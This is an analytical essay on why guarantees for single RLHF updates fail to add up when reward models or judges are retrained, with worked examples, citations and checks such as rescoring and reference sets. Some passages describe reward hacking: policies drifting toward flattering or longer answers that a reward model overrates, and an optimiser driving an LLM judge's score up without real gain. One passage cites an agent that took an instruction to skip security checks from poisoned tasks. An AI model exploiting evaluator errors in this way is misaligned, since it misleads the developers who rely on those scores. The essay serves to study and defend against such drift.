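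One test for compounding drift asks today's raters to compare old and new answers, but it is less reliable if the raters' preferences have changed. If the system's outputs have shaped their taste, they may prefer new answers that the original raters would have called worse. Raters who use the system heavily are therefore not a fully independent source of labels.

The model with changing preferences is the closest of these to RLHF with a retrained evaluator, but it covers only an evaluator that comes to score highly whatever the policy produces. Fine-tuning a judge model on the policy's latest selected outputs might have a similar effect. Outside labels instead move the evaluator towards true utility. In the example with three types of answer, suppose the developers correct the scores after round 1 to equal true utility. In the next round, full answers rise from 29% to 46%, flattering ones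 fall from 57% to 46%, and average true utility rises from 0.46 to 0.60. The theorems with fixed scores don't cover this recovery, or the opposite case in which retraining introduces a new error.

They do suggest that the correction should come early. After ten rounds with the wrong scores, only about 0.1% of the answers would be full ones. A training set of 1,000 answers would then have a 38% chance of containing none. If it did contain none, no evaluator could bring them back by selection alone.

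## What a guarantee for one update promises

Developers who can't tell whether a retraining loop will settle on a good policy can still check each update before they deploy it. A non-degradation guarantee states that an updated policy is no worse than its predecessor, up to a stated tolerance and error probability. Reinforcement learning researchers have developed two main kinds of method that provide such guarantees. One limits how far the policy moves in an update, and the other learns from logged data and keeps the old behaviour where there is too little data. Both assume a reward that never changes, such as the score in a video game.

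### Limiting how far the policy moves

The first kind of guarantee relies on the advantage A(s, a), the extra return (total discounted reward) that the old policy would earn by taking action a once in state s and then continuing as usual. The difference in return between the new policy and the old one is exactly the sum of the old policy's advantages for the new policy's actions, over the states that the new policy visits. If the new policy's average advantage is zero or more in every state, the return can't fall, however much the policy changes.

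Real updates rarely meet that condition. Improving a neural network policy in one state usually changes its behavior in others too, and the advantage estimates contain errors, so the policy gets worse in some states. If the old policy seldom visited those states, the harm looks negligible in the old data, but the new policy may visit them often.

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) deals with this by mixing policies. At each step, the updated policy acts like the old one with probability 1 − m and like a greedier one with probability m. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and returns are rescaled to an average reward per step. If the greedier policy has an average advantage of A on this scale, then setting m to (1 − γ)A/4R, where γ is the discount factor, guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and A = 0.1, m is 0.025% and the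 guaranteed gain is about 0.001. Since A can't exceed R, m never exceeds 0.25% at this discount.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to updates of any form:

return(π_new) ≥ return(π_old) + G − 4γA_max α²/(1 − γ)².

G is the estimated gain, which adds up the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits. A_max is the size of the largest advantage. The step size α is the largest total-variation distance between the two policies in any state. A distance of 0.01 means one percentage point of probability has moved from some actions to others.

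The penalty covers the change in which states the policy visits. If the two policies act side by side and agree whenever they can, they disagree with probability at most α at each step. By step t, they have reached different states with probability at most tα. In any one state, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2αA_max in magnitude, because the old policy's average advantage is zero. Visiting different states can therefore change the expected advantage at step t by at most 2 × tα × 2αA_max. Multiplying by γ^t and summing over all t gives the penalty.

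With γ = 0.99, A_max = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the penalty is 4 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.0001/0.0001, or about 0.4. But G can't exceed 2αA_max/(1 − γ), which is 0.2, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement from any update of this size. Smaller steps do better because G shrinks in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α². The bound can guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.005, and the largest gain it can guarantee is 0.025, at α = 0.0025. The best possible policy could be as much as 10 points better than the current one.

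If a chat assistant writes one answer per prompt and the whole answer counts as a single action, the penalty disappears because the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive. Any rise in the average score of the policy's answers is then a real rise in score, even after a large update, though the scores themselves may be wrong.

### Changing only what the data support

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a method that lets developers choose a performance floor and an error probability δ, such as 5%. The method uses a fifth of the logged data to find a promising candidate policy and the rest to test it. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce a logged sequence of actions, its return counts double. From these weighted returns, the method calculates a lower bound on the candidate's performance that is correct with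 probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is below the floor, the method outputs "No Solution Found" and the developers keep the old policy.

The test data are kept separate because a search over thousands of candidates would otherwise find some that pass by luck. The weights are a bigger problem, because a few sequences can dominate the estimate. If a policy is 10% more likely to take each logged action, a sequence of 100 actions gets a weight of about 14,000. In a standard task with a simulated car, the strictest version of the test needed 900 sequences before it first approved an improvement, while a version that relies on a statistical approximation needed as few as 50.

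In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes count how often the data contains each action in each state. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. They optimise the other probabilities freely. With probability 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the old one up to a tolerance, which falls as N rises.

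The guarantee requires a very large number of visits. One test environment was a grid with 25 cells, four actions, a discount of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, ordinary learning without copying would need about 8 million visits to every pair of state and action. With copying, developers don't need that much data about every pair, but the threshold is no lower for the pairs that the policy may change. The experiments mostly used thresholds of 5 to 20 visits. With 20, the formula gives a tolerance of about 128 before it subtracts the estimated gain, while the old policy's entire return was 0.4.

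The method was still safe in practice. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100,000 random datasets, and in this grid the average of the worst 1% of results almost always matched or exceeded the old policy's performance. A looser variant, which can also drop actions that the data barely cover, has no guarantee but did better in most experiments, so the theorem explains little of the observed safety.

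Both methods need the old policy's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the copying method to cases where these have to be estimated, but developers of a language model can normally get them from the old model itself. Counting is harder, because the same combination of prompt and partial answer almost never occurs twice. The new policy would copy the old one nearly everywhere unless developers counted similar situations together, as Laroche and colleagues did for a simulated helicopter.

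All of these guarantees hold the reward and the environment fixed. They differ in what they compare the new policy with and in how it may fall short:

| | Comparison | Tolerance | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford | Latest policy | None | Depends on the number of samples |
| Schulman and colleagues | Latest policy | None | None, because the theory assumes exact advantages |
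| Thomas and colleagues | A floor that the developers choose | None below the floor | δ per test |
| Laroche and colleagues | The policy that produced the data | Depends on N | δ per update |

The assumption of a fixed environment can fail even without a learned evaluator. Thomas and colleagues point out that companies often retrain their advertising policies daily because conditions change, and that the guarantee is then only approximate.

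### When the guarantees chain

With one exact, fixed reward, guarantees for single updates do add up to a guarantee for the whole sequence. Let M_i(π) be the lower bound of Schulman and colleagues on the return of a policy π, calculated from data on π_i. (They replace α² with the largest KL divergence in any state, which is at least as big.) If the policy doesn't change, the estimated gain and the penalty are both zero, so M_i(π_i) is exactly the return of π_i. The next policy is the one that maximises M_i, and therefore

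return(π_{i+1}) ≥ M_i(π_{i+1}) ≥ M_i(π_i) = return(π_i).

The same argument applies in the next round, which gives return(π_0) ≤ return(π_1) ≤ return(π_2) and so on. The inequalities can be joined because return(π_1) is the same number in both. If the evaluator changes between rounds, V_1(π_1) and V_2(π_1) are different numbers, so the inequalities can no longer be joined.

In the repeated version of their method, Thomas and colleagues avoid needing a chain by keeping the floor at the first policy's estimated performance. The fifth policy may be worse than the fourth, but each approved policy has at most a δ chance of being worse than the floor. Over k tests, the chance of at least one mistaken approval can grow to kδ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this figure from 2δ. The variant used in their experiments reuses old test data, and its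 exact guarantee covers only the first change of policy.

An unbroken chain of guarantees applies only to the reward being measured. It rules out compounding drift if that reward is true utility, but drift can still occur if the reward comes from a frozen reward model with an error, as in the earlier example with flattering answers.

### Steps larger than the theory allows

Even with a fixed reward, working algorithms depart from the theory. Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty in their bound would make steps very small, so their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces it with a cap on the KL divergence between successive policies. The cap applies to the average divergence over states instead of the maximum. An average of 0.01 still allows a divergence of 1 in 1% of states, and such a drastic change can occur in the rarely visited states that cause trouble. The proof also assumes exact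 advantages, which TRPO estimates from samples.

Replacing the penalty with a cap can keep the policy from converging. Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration*, tested both on a choice between two slot machines with noisy payouts. Under a cap, the policy moves as far as it can towards whichever machine looks better in the latest batch. Suppose the average payouts differ by 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each batch has 20 plays and the KL cap is 0.5. At least 13% of batches then favour the wrong machine, and after each of them the policy picks the better machine at most 61% of the time, even if it was almost certain to pick it before. With a penalty, the policy depends on the sum of all past estimates, so the noise averages out and the policy converges.

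PPO, a simpler successor to TRPO that developers have often used for RLHF, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) notes that limiting this ratio is not enough to limit the KL divergence. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that PPO consistently exceeded its ratio limit on a simulated humanoid robot, although the average KL divergence stayed small.

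In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, Sandhu and Parr (2026) calculate how far such steps exceed the theory. With a discount of 0.99, they put the largest safe change in any state at 0.25%. TRPO and PPO hold the average KL divergence at around 0.05, which Sandhu and Parr describe as at least 20 times too large. That figure seems to come from dividing 0.05 by 0.0025, which mixes a KL divergence with a total-variation distance. If actions follow a bell curve, as is common in robot control, and only its centre shifts, a KL divergence of 0.05 corresponds to a total-variation distance of about 0.13. This is 50 times their limit, and 25 times the 0.5% above which the bound of Schulman and colleagues gives no guarantee, so their conclusion holds even though their calculation is rough.

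An update that exceeds the limit won't necessarily make the policy worse, because the bound covers the worst case. TRPO tended to improve steadily in its original experiments. But Sandhu and Parr also show a PPO run that collapsed after about 80 rounds in a small maze with a fixed reward. The value estimates for rarely visited areas were too high, the policy got worse there, and later updates steered it away from the places where new data would have corrected the estimates.

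One proposed remedy is to keep the main policy fixed while a second policy explores, then adopt the second policy once the value estimates stop changing. On 16 Atari games, one version of this method made updates about twice as large as PPO's on average, and its final scores were significantly better in six games and significantly worse in none. The accompanying theorem limits the size of the exploring policy's updates instead of the main policy's. For example, with a discount of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and an average advantage of 1, the exploring policy's last step must change action probabilities by less than 0.005% in every state. The theorem also requires accurate value estimates on the training data, which deep learning can't guarantee.

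### Guarantees with learned values and world models

Two papers from 2025 try to restore guarantees for systems that have to approximate. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) changes how the algorithm estimates values. The estimate for each state and action may not exceed the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows. Applying this condition repeatedly replaces the estimates with actual rewards, so an estimate that satisfies it everywhere can't exceed the true value. The new estimate also may not be lower than the previous one anywhere. Among the estimates that meet both conditions, the algorithm picks the one farthest from the previous estimate.

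The result guarantees that a lower bound on performance never falls, but performance itself still can. If the lower bound rises from 5 to 6 while the true return drops from 9 to 7, the theorem holds even though the policy has got worse. The more cautious version of the method has a guarantee for each step, but Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that this too compares the new policy's true return with the old policy's lower bound. Learning may also stop if the model can't represent a better estimate. For neural networks, they replace the strict conditions with a penalty during training. In tests on five simulated robots, the estimates then mostly stayed below the measured returns, and the policies matched or outperformed those of a standard method.

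*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) studies policies that learn a world model, a network that predicts rewards and the next state. It proves that the true gain from an update is at least the gain measured in the world model minus an error term. The theorem requires that no action become more than 1/γ times as likely as before, which is a rise of about 1% when the discount γ is 0.99. Even then, the error term can exceed the largest possible return. Suppose the world model predicts every transition perfectly but misjudges rewards by 0.001 on average, episodes last 1,000 steps and the update raises probabilities by at most 0.5%. The error term is then about 300, while the return can't exceed 100 if no reward exceeds 1.

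In practice their algorithm uses PPO's soft limit on the ratio, which doesn't strictly enforce the theorem's condition, so the claim that it retains the theoretical guarantees is too strong. The algorithm did match or beat PPO on a set of 57 Atari games. In a small maze, PPO learned to treat two cells as identical although they required different actions, and earned about 4.8, while the new algorithm told them apart and earned about 8.

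A learned reward model resembles the reward half of a world model, and for single answers the same reasoning gives a much simpler bound. If the update makes no answer more than D times as likely as before, the new policy encounters each of the reward model's errors at most D times as often, so

gain in U ≥ gain in V − (D + 1) × average |V − U| on the old policy's answers.

Developers could estimate the last average from outside labels. In the earlier praise example, the reward model gave one undeserved point to the 10% of answers that praised the user, so its average error was 0.1. The update raised the share of praise to 45%, which made those answers 4.5 times as likely and raised the average score by 0.35, although the true gain was zero. The bound is 0.35 − 5.5 × 0.1 = −0.2, so a test based on it would not have certified the update as an improvement.

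## Why safe steps can add up to a loss when the evaluator changes

If developers retrain the evaluator between rounds, guarantees for single updates no longer combine into a guarantee for the whole sequence. A few lines of algebra show how much true utility a policy can lose as a result.

Let V_k(π) be the average score that evaluator V_k gives to the outputs of policy π, in the same units as true utility U. The evaluator's error on that policy is

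e_k(π) = V_k(π) − U(π),

which is positive if V_k overrates the policy. In round k the developers compare π_k with π_{k−1}, and the measured gain is V_k(π_k) − V_k(π_{k−1}). Writing each score as true utility plus error gives

U(π_k) − U(π_{k−1}) = measured gain − [e_k(π_k) − e_k(π_{k−1})].

Over K rounds the true changes add up to

U(π_K) − U(π_0) = sum of measured gains − Σ [e_k(π_k) − e_k(π_{k−1})],

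where the sum runs from k = 1 to K. This holds for any policies and any evaluators. A reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter, because a constant added to all of V_k's scores drops out of each difference.

If the evaluator never changes, the sum is [e(π_1) − e(π_0)] + [e(π_2) − e(π_1)] + …, and every error except the first and the last cancels, leaving e(π_K) − e(π_0). Suppose the evaluator is never wrong by more than ε in either direction. (Here ε is the limit on the evaluator's error, not the tolerance of an approval test.) Then a policy that passes a "no worse" test in every round has lost at most 2ε, regardless of the number of rounds.

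If the developers retrain the evaluator, V_1 and V_2 can have different errors on π_1, so the two errors may not cancel. The loss can then be as large as 2ε in each round and 2Kε over K rounds.

### A sequence that reaches the worst case

Suppose true utility runs from 0 to 1, the first policy is perfect, and every evaluator is accurate to within 0.01. Each update makes the policy 0.02 worse. Each evaluator underrates the old policy by 0.01 and overrates the new one by 0.01, so it gives them equal scores.

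| Round | Old policy: true utility | Old policy: score | New policy: true utility | New policy: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Every update passes a test that allows no measured loss, yet after 50 rounds the total loss is 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1. If each update lost 0.019 instead of 0.02, the measured gain would be 0.001 per round, while the total loss would still be 0.95. With a single fixed evaluator of the same accuracy, the undetected loss could not exceed 0.02.

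Safe steps can add up to a loss because each policy scores higher as the challenger than it later does as the baseline. π_1 scores 0.99 as the challenger under V_1 but 0.97 as the baseline under V_2.

The earlier example of an assistant whose answers keep getting longer follows the same pattern, with less contrived errors. When answers grow from 300 to 320 words, the reward model scores the old ones correctly but overrates the new ones by 0.64, so a measured gain of 0.2 is a true loss of 0.44.

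### Frozen and retrained evaluators

Developers may still have good reason to retrain the evaluator. A frozen evaluator may be accurate to within ε only on outputs like those it was trained on, and its error may reach a much larger value E once the policy produces different outputs. Freezing the evaluator then risks a loss of up to 2E in total, while retraining it risks a loss of up to 2ε in every round. The two bounds are equal after E/ε rounds, which is 20 rounds if E = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. With those values, the bound for retraining is 0.1 after five rounds and 1.0 after 50, while the bound for the frozen evaluator stays at 0.4.

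The break-even point is only rough. A frozen evaluator that trained on π_0's answers may have an error of just 0.01 on those answers, which would lower its bound to 0.21 and the break-even point to about ten rounds. But E may keep growing as the policy moves away from π_0, and if it grows by 0.02 or more per round, the frozen evaluator never gets the better bound. The bounds also assume that every error points in the worst direction, so a real loop could lose far less or gain in every round.

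*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case of the frozen evaluator. One version has 20 tasks and a time limit. The first program solves all 20 tasks, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail another. After ten updates it solves ten tasks quickly and fails the other ten, so its score has risen from 0 to 10 while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. In the identity above, the measured gain is 10 and the evaluator's error rises by 20, from −20 to 0, so the true change is 10 − 20 = −10.

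Moser and colleagues present this as guarantees failing to carry over from one round to the next. That is correct for true utility, but the whole loss comes from one large initial error, which is that slow answers get no credit. They recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the error.

In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, retraining the reward model clearly did better than freezing it. Policies trained against the first reward model had negative gold scores once their KL divergence from the starting policy exceeded about 200, while those trained against the fourth-round reward models kept positive scores even at large divergences. This fits the bounds, since four rounds is well short of break-even in the example and the labels came from outside the loop.

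A retrained evaluator can also improve. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge model that trained alongside the policy it scored went from 92.61% to 93.95% on a fixed benchmark for reward models. This gain is reassuring about the judge's general ability, but it doesn't limit the judge's error on the latest policy's outputs, which is what matters here.

### Why the errors favour the new policy

The worst case happens only if the evaluator overrates the new policy round after round. That would be unlikely if its errors were random, but developers pick the update with the best score, which favours candidates that the evaluator overrates.

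Suppose the developers train ten candidates per round, each 0.01 worse than the current policy, perhaps because every update slightly damages skills that the evaluator hardly tests. The evaluator scores the current policy correctly. Its errors on the candidates follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, and they are new in every round. The top-scoring candidate is overrated by 0.015 on average, and it scores higher than the current policy in 82% of rounds. Each approval makes the policy 0.01 worse, so the expected loss over 50 rounds is about 0.41, even though the evaluators are unbiased.

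With a fixed evaluator, the same errors would do much less damage. A policy that won because it was overrated would keep its inflated score, and the next candidate would have to beat that score. Among the 500 candidates of 50 rounds, the largest error would typically be about 0.03, so the total loss would be unlikely to exceed that. Retraining the evaluator corrects the current policy's inflated score, but this also makes it easier for the next overrated candidate to win.

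Statisticians call this selection effect the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) lists several definitions. One of them, the gap between the chosen option's estimated and true values, corresponds to e_k(π_k).

Companies that test product features face the same problem. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler proves that if a company launches only features whose estimated gains exceed some threshold, the sum of those estimates will, on average, overstate the true total gain. By Kessler's formula, a feature with no effect that still passes the usual 5% significance test will have an estimate about 2.3 standard errors too high. For features that met a standard launch rule at Amazon in 2023, correcting for this bias reduced the estimated total gain by nearly 60%. The corrected total was still positive, so selection had exaggerated the gain but had not hidden a loss. A loss requires the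 typical candidate to be worse than the current policy, as in the example with ten candidates.

Running more rounds doesn't average the bias away. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that the bias shrinks with the number of people in each experiment but not with the number of experiments. The paper proposes choosing the winner with one part of the data and measuring its gain with another. Policy developers could do this by measuring gains with labels that neither the evaluator nor the policy trained on. That would remove errors due to chance, but not a preference for praise shared by the raters who produced the training labels and those who produced the new ones.

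Training also searches for errors far more actively than choosing among ten candidates does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that an optimiser favours outputs on which the judge and the real task diverge, because points are easiest to gain there. In one case a judge's score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, which looked the same on the scoreboard as a real improvement. Revising the judge didn't reliably help. In six rounds of calibration on 54 expert-labelled code repositories, four rounds of rewriting the judge's scoring instructions brought no progress. The only gain came from constraining the order in which the judge generated its output.

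### When the losses stay small

Some of an evaluator's error, such as a fondness for praise shared by all the raters, stays the same from round to round. This part cancels as it would with a fixed evaluator, and causes a total loss of at most twice its size. Only the part that changes with retraining can add up over the rounds.

The changing part of the error does little harm if it averages out. Suppose the net error in each round, e_k(π_k) − e_k(π_{k−1}), is independent of earlier rounds, zero on average and typically about 0.01 in size. The typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 50 rounds it is about 0.07. But choosing the top-scoring candidate makes the average error positive. Even a pass-or-fail test does so to some degree, because overrated updates pass more often.

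New outside labels can shrink the errors, but the total possible loss stays bounded only if the errors shrink fast enough. If the developers add an equal batch of labels in each round and train on all of them, sampling error falls roughly as 1/√k. Starting from ε = 0.01, the largest possible loss is then 0.26 after 50 rounds and 0.87 after 500, and it keeps growing without limit. If the pool of labels grows by 20% per round instead, the error falls by about 9% per round and the total never exceeds 0.23. But 50 rounds at that rate would multiply the pool by about 9,000. This calculation also leaves out errors that more labels can't fix, such as those of a reward model too simple to be right about every answer.

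A contracting loop limits the loss in another way, because the policy moves less in each round. If similar policies receive similar errors, the net error shrinks along with the steps. If the net error is at most 0.02 in the first round and the steps shrink by a fifth each round, the total loss from these errors is at most 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.1 over any number of rounds.

### A fixed judge that approves a cycle

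The cancellation for fixed evaluators relies on the evaluator giving each policy a single score. Many judges only compare two outputs at a time, and they can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose a judge compares policies on accuracy, clarity and brevity and prefers whichever wins on at least two of them.

| Policy | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
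| π_1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| π_2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| π_3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The judge prefers π_1 to π_0 for its clarity and brevity, π_2 to π_1 for its accuracy and brevity, and π_3 to π_2 for its accuracy and clarity. Yet π_3 is 0.3 worse than π_0 on all three criteria. The pattern can repeat with the same loss each time, even though the judge never changes and assesses every criterion correctly. A fixed reward model can't score every step of such a cycle as an improvement, because its scores put all policies in one order.

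### Checks that reach across rounds

A better automatic test can reduce ε but can't remove it for every possible system. Moser and colleagues prove that no program that always finishes can approve every real improvement and nothing else, because a candidate could run the test on itself and then behave badly if the test approves it. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to a test that consults people. Looking for losses that build up between rounds is more useful for ordinary loops.

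One way is to score the same policies with both the old and the new evaluator. Regrouping the error terms in the identity shows what this can reveal:

Σ [e_k(π_k) − e_k(π_{k−1})] = e_K(π_K) − e_1(π_0) + Σ [V_k(π_k) − V_{k+1}(π_k)],

where the last sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. True utility has dropped out of that sum, so developers can measure it. Each term is the fall in a policy's score when the next evaluator rescores it. In the worst-case sequence every policy falls by 0.02, which makes 0.98 over the 49 changes of evaluator and leaves only 0.02 of the loss hidden.

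With reward models, such a fall could just mean that the zero point has moved. Developers can avoid this problem by using the new evaluator to rescore the policies from before and after the last update. V_1 scored π_0 and π_1 equally. V_2 scores π_1 at 0.97, and if it is also accurate to within 0.01 on π_0, it must score π_0 at 0.99 or higher. Developers would therefore discover the first bad update one round later.

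*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends rescoring saved systems in this way, under identical test conditions, to separate changes in the evaluator from changes in the system. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the revised criteria need checking too, since a disagreement between two evaluators doesn't show which is right.

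Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) settled that question for code in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. In their system, coding agents improve together with AI reviewers that grade their patches. On 337 patches judged by both the final reviewer and earlier ones, the final reviewer accepted 19% of those that failed the software's tests, down from 85%, and 47% of those that passed, down from 89%. Rescoring alone would have shown only that the reviewer had become stricter. The test results showed that it had also become more accurate, with accuracy averaged across the two groups rising from 52% to 64%.

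A more demanding version trains the policy on the lowest score an answer gets from any evaluator so far. Wolf and colleagues tried this, and with their larger reward models, the results after four rounds were close to those from pooling all the labels. However, no form of cross-scoring can detect an error that all the evaluators share.

Developers can catch some shared errors by checking each new evaluator against a protected reference set, a collection of outputs with outside labels that nobody uses for training. The system of Iacob and colleagues freezes its reviewer for a stretch of the search, replaces it only if a challenger does better on such a set, and then deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer. The guarantees for the search hold only within one stretch. If the estimates of a reviewer's quality are accurate to within η, each replacement can make the reviewer up to 2η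 worse on the reference set, so eleven replacements with η = 0.01 could lower its score by up to 0.22. In practice, the code reviewer's score rose from 0.03 to 0.48 over eleven replacements. Testing every candidate on the complete set would remove the risk of a decline, but only for the examples in the set.

Even a small reference set can matter a great deal. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed an automatic metric together with the skills it scored, and kept the metric consistent with ten reference items. When they removed this safeguard, the metric became useless and, according to Pu and colleagues, passed almost every report.

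A reference set that developers collect today has no examples of the tricks that π_30 will discover. In the paper-writing experiments of Iacob and colleagues, the system therefore collected AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A reference set can also be too insensitive to detect some changes. Pu and colleagues describe test suites designed to detect changes in a coding agent's behaviour. These suites rejected only 59.9% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, though the project's own tests rejected just 25.3%.

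Comparing every new policy with a fixed early one keeps losses from accumulating. If the developers approve π_k only when V_k scores it at least as high as π_0, the total loss can't exceed 2ε after any number of rounds, because the comparison involves only one evaluator's errors on two policies. The same comparison exposes the pairwise judge's cycle, because the judge would prefer π_0 to π_3 on every criterion.

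Comparing policies ten rounds apart also takes fewer human ratings. If U is the share of acceptable answers, raters would have to judge roughly 5,000 answers from each policy to detect a loss of 0.02 in one round. After ten such rounds, the total loss is 0.2, and raters need to judge only about 50 answers from each policy to detect it.

A policy could improve for 30 rounds, lose everything it had gained and still pass a comparison with the starting policy, so developers should compare it with the best earlier policy as well. The evaluator also has to remain accurate on the old policy's answers, which is doubtful if it trains only on recent ones.

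Rolling back to an earlier version is the last resort once a check has found a loss, and more training is a poor substitute for it. When Wolf and colleagues continued training an overoptimised policy with a retrained reward model, the average gold score didn't get above zero in the third and fourth rounds, while runs that restarted from the initial policy kept improving. Pu and colleagues describe a self-improving agent that picked up from poisoned tasks an instruction to skip security checks on websites. Its successors kept writing insecure code after further rounds on clean tasks.

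Developers therefore have to restore the earlier policy itself, along with its evaluator. If they go back to π_10 but keep V_40, the next round starts with an evaluator trained on outputs from the policies they just discarded. They also need to know how far back to go. In the worst-case sequence, every round does the same small amount of damage, so only π_0 is free of loss.

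## How tolerated losses and mistaken approvals accumulate

Even if developers could measure true utility directly and never changed how they measured it, a long run of approved updates could still make a system worse. Approval tests usually permit a small loss and sometimes give the wrong result, and both effects grow with the number of updates.

Tolerated losses add up across releases. If each release may lose one point of accuracy, twenty releases can lose twenty points even if every approval is correct under the test. The earlier limit on losses under a fixed evaluator doesn't apply, because it assumed that no update lowered the measured score.

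Developers need a tolerance because no finite test can show that two models are exactly equal. Suppose an old and a new model are equally accurate, but on 9% of questions one is right and the other wrong. If developers accept a 5% chance of approving a bad update, they need about 7,700 questions to approve the new model 90% of the time with a tolerance of one point, and about 31,000 with a tolerance of half a point. With no tolerance, the new model passes only 5% of the time, however many questions they use.

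Mistaken approvals also accumulate. If developers test fifty harmful candidates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The 5% applies to candidates right at the edge of the tolerance, and worse candidates pass less often. A candidate that loses two points instead of the permitted one passes the test with 7,700 questions about two times in a million, and a test with only 500 questions about 0.8% of the time. So unless the test is small, most mistakenly approved updates are only slightly worse than the tolerance allows.

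Reusing one test set makes mistaken approvals more likely. Suppose the current model answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the developers try 1,000 candidates that guess at random. About 18 of them will score above 60, and the best will score about 66. On new questions, that best candidate would score about 50, another case of the winner's curse.

### Bio-creep in medical software

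A new drug can win approval if a trial shows that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the last one approved, effectiveness can decline from one drug to the next. Statisticians call this decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined whether automatic approval of software updates would have the same effect.

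The simulated software diagnoses whether a patient has a disease. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it lowers neither measure by more than five points and improves at least one.

In one simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Each update is acceptable on its own, but every pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points. This simulation had 200 time steps. Another had 100, in which the candidates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with these average results:

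| Approval policy | Gradual decline: updates approved | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Alternating: updates approved | Alternating: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | not reported | not reported | 98 | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
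| Compare with every approved version | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

Comparing each candidate with the latest version allowed small losses to accumulate across updates, a problem called bio-creep. Sensitivity fell by about seven points, more than the loss allowed in any single update, and specificity fell by almost as much.

Comparing with the first version prevented this, but in the alternating simulation the system repeatedly lost gains that it had already made.

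The policy in the last row did well in both simulations. It tests a candidate against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable relative to any earlier approved version. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in a moving window of about 15 steps. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. A variant that adds to the allowance for clear improvements gave almost identical results in both simulations.

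The allowance renews itself, so this isn't a lifetime guarantee, and over 200 steps it permits about 2.5 bad approvals. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an indefinite guarantee would block too many good updates, and they suggest that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years.

Stricter approval policies also delay good updates. When every candidate improved both measures by four points, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under the strictest policy, 77.1% with comparisons to the latest version and 79.0% with no test. All three ended at about 80%.

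The policy also failed when the ranking of models changed over time. In one simulation, the candidates were worse than the current version on average but better at certain moments. The policy approved some of them at those moments, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% when the software was never updated. So the guarantee depends on a stable measure of quality, which a loop with a retrained evaluator doesn't have.

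### Spending a fixed error budget

If the measure is stable, developers can limit mistaken approvals over an unlimited sequence. They choose the total chance δ of ever making one, and divide it among the tests. For test k, one possible allowance is

α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances for the first K tests add up to δ[1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is less than δ. With δ = 5%, the first test may err 2.5% of the time, the second 0.83% and the fiftieth 0.002%. The chance of approving at least one of fifty harmful candidates is at most 4.9%, instead of 92%.

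*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) builds a method for self-improving systems on this idea. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. The method replaces the proof with a statistical test on a stated measure of utility.

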